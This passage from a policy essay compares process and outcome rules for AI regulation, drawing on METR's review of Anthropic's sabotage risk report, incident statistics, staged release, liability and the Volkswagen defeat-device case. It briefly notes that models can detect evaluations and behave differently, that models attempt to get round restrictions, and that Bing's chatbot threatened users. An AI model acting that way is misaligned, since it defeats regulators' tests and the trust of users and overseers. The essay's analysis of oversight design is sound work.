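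The review was closer to the repeat measurements in Gujarat than a document check would have been, but METR took no samples of its own. It relied on Anthropic's records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to deceive it. Its final verdict on the August report came 16 weeks after the date the report covered, by which time a company may already be using a newer model.

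Careful review of the document can still lead the developer to revise it. When METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared revisions, which METR assessed in an updated review. A regulator could demand such revisions without access to any secrets, but the August case shows why a well-argued document may still need checking against internal data.

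### The dispute over process rules for AI

Coglianese and Crum favour management rules because AI's uses vary so widely. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which works only if someone knows where the road runs, and a management rule to a leash, which gives the dog some freedom but needs a person holding the other end. For example, a ban on using race in a model may fail because the model can infer race from postcodes. A firm with a duty to look for discrimination has to search for such proxies.

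Their approach allows fixed rules where lawmakers can define the danger. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. The EU's 2026 amendment added a fixed rule. Since 2 December, it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. They would also supervise a developer with a bad record more closely, for instance by requiring more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of its plan.

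Coglianese and Crum illustrate the benefit of outside review with a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software could not classify her or predict whether their paths would meet. The person supervising the car was distracted. They suggest that a regulator or auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible, but the reviewers in Wales had a written requirement in front of them and still missed that its test was empty.

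The variety of AI's uses also weakens their argument. If nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose model might do, an auditor cannot easily tell whether the company's list of risks is complete. Defenders can answer that the company knows more than the auditor and will learn from the model's use if it keeps looking for problems. This assumes that the company wants to find them, but a company that finds a dangerous ability in its new model faces a delay that its competitors may not.

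Another objection is that the evidence for planning rules comes from other fields, and no study has shown that a documentation duty made any kind of software safer. Collecting data on errors now, before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, would let researchers compare the periods before and after. New York did not do this before its own rules took effect. Delaying the Act until such a study exists would be a worse response, because without rules there may be no records to study.

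The defenders' case is stronger for catastrophic risks. A regulator can't wait for disasters to provide outcome evidence, and a model that has never helped anyone build a weapon may not yet have had a capable user who asked in the right way. Written limits at least commit a company before it knows its next model's test results. Without Anthropic's threshold and its private report, METR would have had no claim to check.

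The frontier laws mostly let companies decide whether to allow outside review. METR got access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Mowshowitz notes that the trust overseeing the company had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. The EU code comes closest to making outside evaluation routine, but the provider usually selects the evaluator and can skip the evaluation by showing that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. California and New York do not require an outside evaluator or access to the data behind the published report.

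## Outcome-based rules for AI and what they would require

The AI Act and the frontier laws mostly require companies to write documents. To enforce an outcome rule, a regulator would need a count of harms, a measure of how much people used the system, a benchmark harm rate, and a way to check the figures. Five designs could supply some of this evidence.

| Design | What it measures | Who holds the data |
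|---|---|---|
| Incident reports with exposure counts | Harms per million uses | The developer and the businesses that use the system |
| Comparison with a human baseline | The system's error or injury rate against people's on the same task | The developer for the system; police, hospitals or insurers for people |
| Staged release with preset stopping points | Incidents or test results at each stage, against a limit set in advance | The developer |
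| Liability or insurance | Claims and compensation | Courts, insurers and the company's own files |
| Tests by auditors whom the regulator assigns | Results of tests that the auditor runs | The auditor and the regulator |

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five elements for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. The plan relies mainly on tests and inspection, but it would also gather outcome evidence through a duty to disclose serious incidents.

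### Incident reports and exposure counts

Twenty incident reports in a month could mean that a system is dangerous or only that it is popular. Suppose people use a system a million times a month and it normally causes 10 incidents, such as wrong medical advice that puts someone in hospital. The number will vary by chance. If incidents happen independently and average λ a month, the chance of exactly *k* in a given month is

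e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

This formula, the Poisson distribution, helps a regulator decide how many incidents should trigger an investigation. With an average of 10 incidents a month, about 5% of months will have 16 or more. A regulator that investigates at 16 would have a false alarm about once every 20 months.

| Situation | Average number of reports | Chance of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate, full reporting | 10 | 5% |
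| Rate rises by half, full reporting | 15 | 43% |
| Rate doubles, full reporting | 20 | 84% |
| Rate doubles, half the incidents unreported | 10 | 5% |

In the last case the regulator sees the same numbers as in a normal month. This could easily happen, because a company whose system is getting worse has the most to lose from each report. If half the incidents had always gone unreported, the normal count would be 5 reports, and the regulator could lower the alarm threshold to 10. It would then get a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect a doubling 54% of the time. Collecting reports over two million uses would bring the chance of detection back to 84%.

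Better reporting can also trigger an investigation. If the normal figure of 10 dates from a period when half the incidents went unreported, a company that starts to report them all will average 20 and face an investigation in 84% of months, although its system is no worse. A regulator can estimate the unreported share by comparing the company's reports with an outside list. If hospitals know of 24 incidents and only 12 of them appear in the company's reports, the company is probably reporting about half.

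The count of uses needs checking too. A company could hide a doubled incident rate by counting each message as a use when it previously counted each conversation. The rule therefore has to define the unit and keep it the same from year to year. For an AI agent that works for hours on one request, an hour of work may be a better unit than a request. The AI Act's monitoring duties do not require providers to report any such count.

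Even honest incident reports miss harms that nobody connects with the system, such as an unfair rejection by hiring software. They also miss gradual harms, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise.

### Performance against a human baseline

The alarm detects a change from the system's own past, so it would never go off for a system that has always been equally dangerous. Comparing the system with people doing the same work avoids this problem. The crash rates of driverless cars are the most developed example, but they are hard to produce. Teoh and colleagues consider their method of reading each crash account unsustainable as fleets grow, and note that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage.

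For many uses of AI, nobody has measured how well people do the same tasks. The choice of baseline can also determine the result. A chatbot that answers medical questions may look dangerous compared with a doctor but helpful compared with a web search or no advice. A company can choose the weaker comparison, or test its system only on easy questions. A regulator could prevent this by setting the baseline and the mix of tasks before anyone sees the results.

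General-purpose models add another difficulty. Coglianese and Crum point out that developers reconfigure models and feed them new data, often quite rapidly, so last year's comparison may not apply to the current version.

A good average can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose doctors miss a diagnosis in 1,000 of 100,000 patients, and a program misses 500. If 200 of the patients have a rare condition, the doctors might miss 20 of them while the program misses all 200. A regulator would have to compare results for separate groups of patients, though the smallest groups provide the least data.

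### Staged release with preset stopping points

Both designs described so far may need a lot of use, and therefore some harm, before they produce a result. A staged release limits how many people face the risk in the meantime. The developer gives a small group access, counts incidents, and widens access only if the count stays below a limit.

For the system with 10 incidents per million uses, a first stage of 100,000 uses would produce one incident on average. Suppose the rule is to stop at four incidents. A system with the normal rate would reach four about 2% of the time, one with twice that rate about 14% of the time, and one with ten times that rate about 99% of the time. Early stages are therefore likely to catch gross faults but miss moderate ones.

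The developer has to set the incident limit in advance. Otherwise it could see four incidents and decide that the limit should have been five, or extend the stage until a week with few incidents improves the average. It can also choose careful customers for the first stage, and people who want to misuse the system may wait until everyone has access.

Proposals for frontier models apply the same idea to development, but use test results instead of incidents. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. The first relies on public pressure, and the last legally requires both the tests and the pause. Antitrust law is an obstacle to versions in which competitors agree to pause together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends thresholds at which development must halt and checkpoints at which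 developers must present a safety case before continuing.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will start work inside the companies that build them. A rule whose first stage begins at public release would miss this period. Amodei's plan would cover it by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones.

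Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do such research. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These delays leave time for checks, but a waiting period can halt the work only if the company has decided which findings would extend it.

### Liability and insurance

Courts and insurers measure harm in money. If a company must pay for the injuries its system causes, it has a reason to prevent them, and the regulator does not have to choose a method or a limit. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how much people use the system, so it may collect the exposure data that regulators lack.

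Injured people have to prove their case, and much of the evidence is in the company's files. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice that warns firms against writing such evidence down. In its example, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, and the email later helps the other side in a lawsuit. The researchers therefore want a legal duty to document risks, and would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. A company could still settle privately before a court sees the evidence.

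Liability works poorly for small harms spread over many people, because few will sue over a slightly worse loan offer. It also works poorly for very large harms. If a company worth $20 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, the average cost to society is $2 billion a year. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its own average cost is at most $20 million a year, or 1% of the total. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, but insurers would have no past disasters on which to base the premium.

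### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

An outcome rule can fail even if the limit is clear and the harm is easy to measure. The United States limits the nitrogen oxides that a car may emit, because these gases help form harmful ozone. Manufacturers can meet the limit in any way they like. Regulators checked compliance in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers.

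Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice that lists clues the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

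The discovery came from outside the regulatory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on five routes in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also went through the official laboratory test.

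| Car | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | No test | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route |

The second Volkswagen also averaged six times the limit on a nearly 4,000 km trip between California and Washington State. It met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on. The team warned that the results applied only to these three cars. But none of the cars had shown a fault code, and the laboratory results suggested that the pollution controls worked, so a breakdown was an unlikely explanation. Sixteen months after the report, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal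 penalty, on top of a $14.7 billion civil settlement.

Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes an earlier case the EPA faced, in which makers of heavy truck engines in the 1990s programmed them to pass at the speeds and loads used in the official test. After an extended time on the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. They emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers disputed that they had installed illegal devices, and settled for $83 million in 1998.

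Coglianese and Nash conclude that the EPA could have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal. The freedom that makes an outcome rule attractive, they argue, also lets a firm design its products to pass the test, so the rule can only be as effective as the test. They want regulators to predict how firms might respond to a test and then keep looking for signs of evasion.

A test can also go wrong without any cheating. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), Coglianese gives the example of early American airbags. The official test used dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed airbags to protect a body of that size. These airbags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes.

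Europe had a similar gap between laboratory and road. In tests of diesel cars from before 2017, ICCT found suspicious emissions in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages it reviewed, using a threshold it had developed itself. The European Commission had been working on a road test since 2007. Since 1 September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as an improved laboratory test. The road test allows for measurement error. The limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the first version of the test let them emit 2.1 times as much, or 168. The multiple later fell to 1.43 and, in September 2023, to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams.

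Authorities in Europe must also test cars already on the road and look for illegal software. EUbusiness reported that the Commission planned to let independent third parties run such checks too.

The effect seems to have been large. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports road measurements of 117 cars, using the same method for older and newer models. Most diesels from before the change exceeded the laboratory limits, some by several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new test met its limits. Other improvements in technology may explain part of the fall in emissions, and the results hold only for the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules cover.

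Current AI models can often detect that they are being evaluated, so a model could behave differently in a regulator's test even if nobody had programmed it to do so.

### Auditors who run the tests

Europe's authorities now measure cars on sale themselves. For AI, a regulator could assign auditors to test the models and pay them from a central fund, a system that cut false pollution reports by about 80% in the Gujarat experiment. The auditors would report their results directly to the regulator, so it would not have to rely on the company's account of them.

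Stanton reports that Amodei's plan includes mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. The government could block a frontier model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

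Licensing testers doesn't determine who chooses among them, so a developer could still look for a lenient one. A law based on Amodei's plan would be stronger if the agency assigned each tester and the company had no say in the tester's payment.

The plan would also give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices and controls. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Evaluators could see how a company uses a model internally and whether it reports its incidents. They might also grow too comfortable with the staff, as may have happened with FDA investigators who kept returning to the same factory, so a law could require companies to accept new evaluators every year or two.

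Scale AI, which would gain business from such a scheme, argues that the US government could start immediately without new legislation. The government would choose which risks to test for, outside evaluators would build and run the tests, and developers would sign agreements to give access before release. However, a developer could refuse to sign.

The quality of the tests is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework proposed by OpenAI gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, risk thresholds or the organisations that would do the assessing. Most of these still had to be developed, largely by policymakers.

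Companies could influence those choices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's earlier plan partly because Anthropic was winning the commercial race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution. A company's interest in a proposal does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the company write the tests.

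A developer could also train a model on questions that resemble the official tests, or submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. Auditors could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and repeating them through ordinary customer accounts after release. They would still miss dangers nobody had thought to test for, much as the first airbag tests missed the danger to children. Harms outside the listed subjects, such as discrimination or bad medical advice, would need other rules.

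### Harms that cannot wait for a count

Regulators cannot wait for AI systems to help cause epidemics in order to measure how often this happens, but they could limit estimated risk instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could enforce a maximum, such as an existential risk (the chance of a catastrophe like human extinction) of less than 1% per month. The group calls this its best guess at the ideal system, but says that it needs more preparation and would be difficult to carry out well.

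Nobody could check the example, a 1% monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe, by counting catastrophes, even though it looks like an outcome rule. A 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was below 1% a month would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe and without changes to the models. Assessors would have to estimate the risk from tests and arguments, as they do for SIL 4 railway systems.

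Regulators can, however, count warning signs, such as a model's attempts to get round its restrictions or dangerous requests that slip past a filter. These happen often enough for regulators to calculate a rate, as with the computer restarts on the Cambrian line. But nobody knows how often such events would lead to a disaster, and some disasters may have no warning signs.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence of harm before acting would systematically neglect some risks, because familiar and easily measured harms produce the most evidence and companies control much of the information. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Their main historical cases are tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies delayed regulation by insisting that the evidence was still too weak. They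 also mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. That record was weak evidence of safety, since nine flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as 28% per flight.

They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules. Limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on a certain use, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, monitoring reports after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a national AI institute.

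Opponents argue that governments should not impose costly rules to prevent dangers that nobody has observed. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, took this position when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first understand the *marginal* risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing software. Narayanan and Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, consider probability estimates of catastrophe from very advanced AI meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. This is a serious objection to a limit such as 1% a month.

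In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position, wanting strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticise the paper's proposed milestones as too vague, and note that five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the paper did not disclose. Those ties are a reason for scrutiny, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

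The two sides' positions are closer than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, although they did not say how regulators should act on them. California took a similar approach after the veto by passing SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure.

Casper and colleagues are probably too optimistic about process rules. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", which is reasonable for a short form. Some of their other measures require much longer documents, and New York's hiring law shows that companies can publish audits without revealing much. They recognise this danger and would rely on outside scrutiny and the courts to keep companies honest. Of the 15 measures, incident reporting and monitoring after release come closest to providing outcome evidence, and neither would be much use without a count of how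 often people used the system.

Their argument also does not justify the power to block a model, which is a substantive rule in their sense. Supporters of that power need to show that the danger is already serious enough. In June 2026 Amodei argued that it was, and that laws should go beyond transparency to binding tests like those for aircraft. If the government wrongly blocks a safe model, the developer loses sales and users lose the model's benefits until the government reverses the decision, but if it wrongly allows a model that helps someone release a dangerous virus, it cannot undo the harm. This difference supports letting the government block models for a small number of extreme dangers, provided that the company can appeal and the government must review each decision by a set date.
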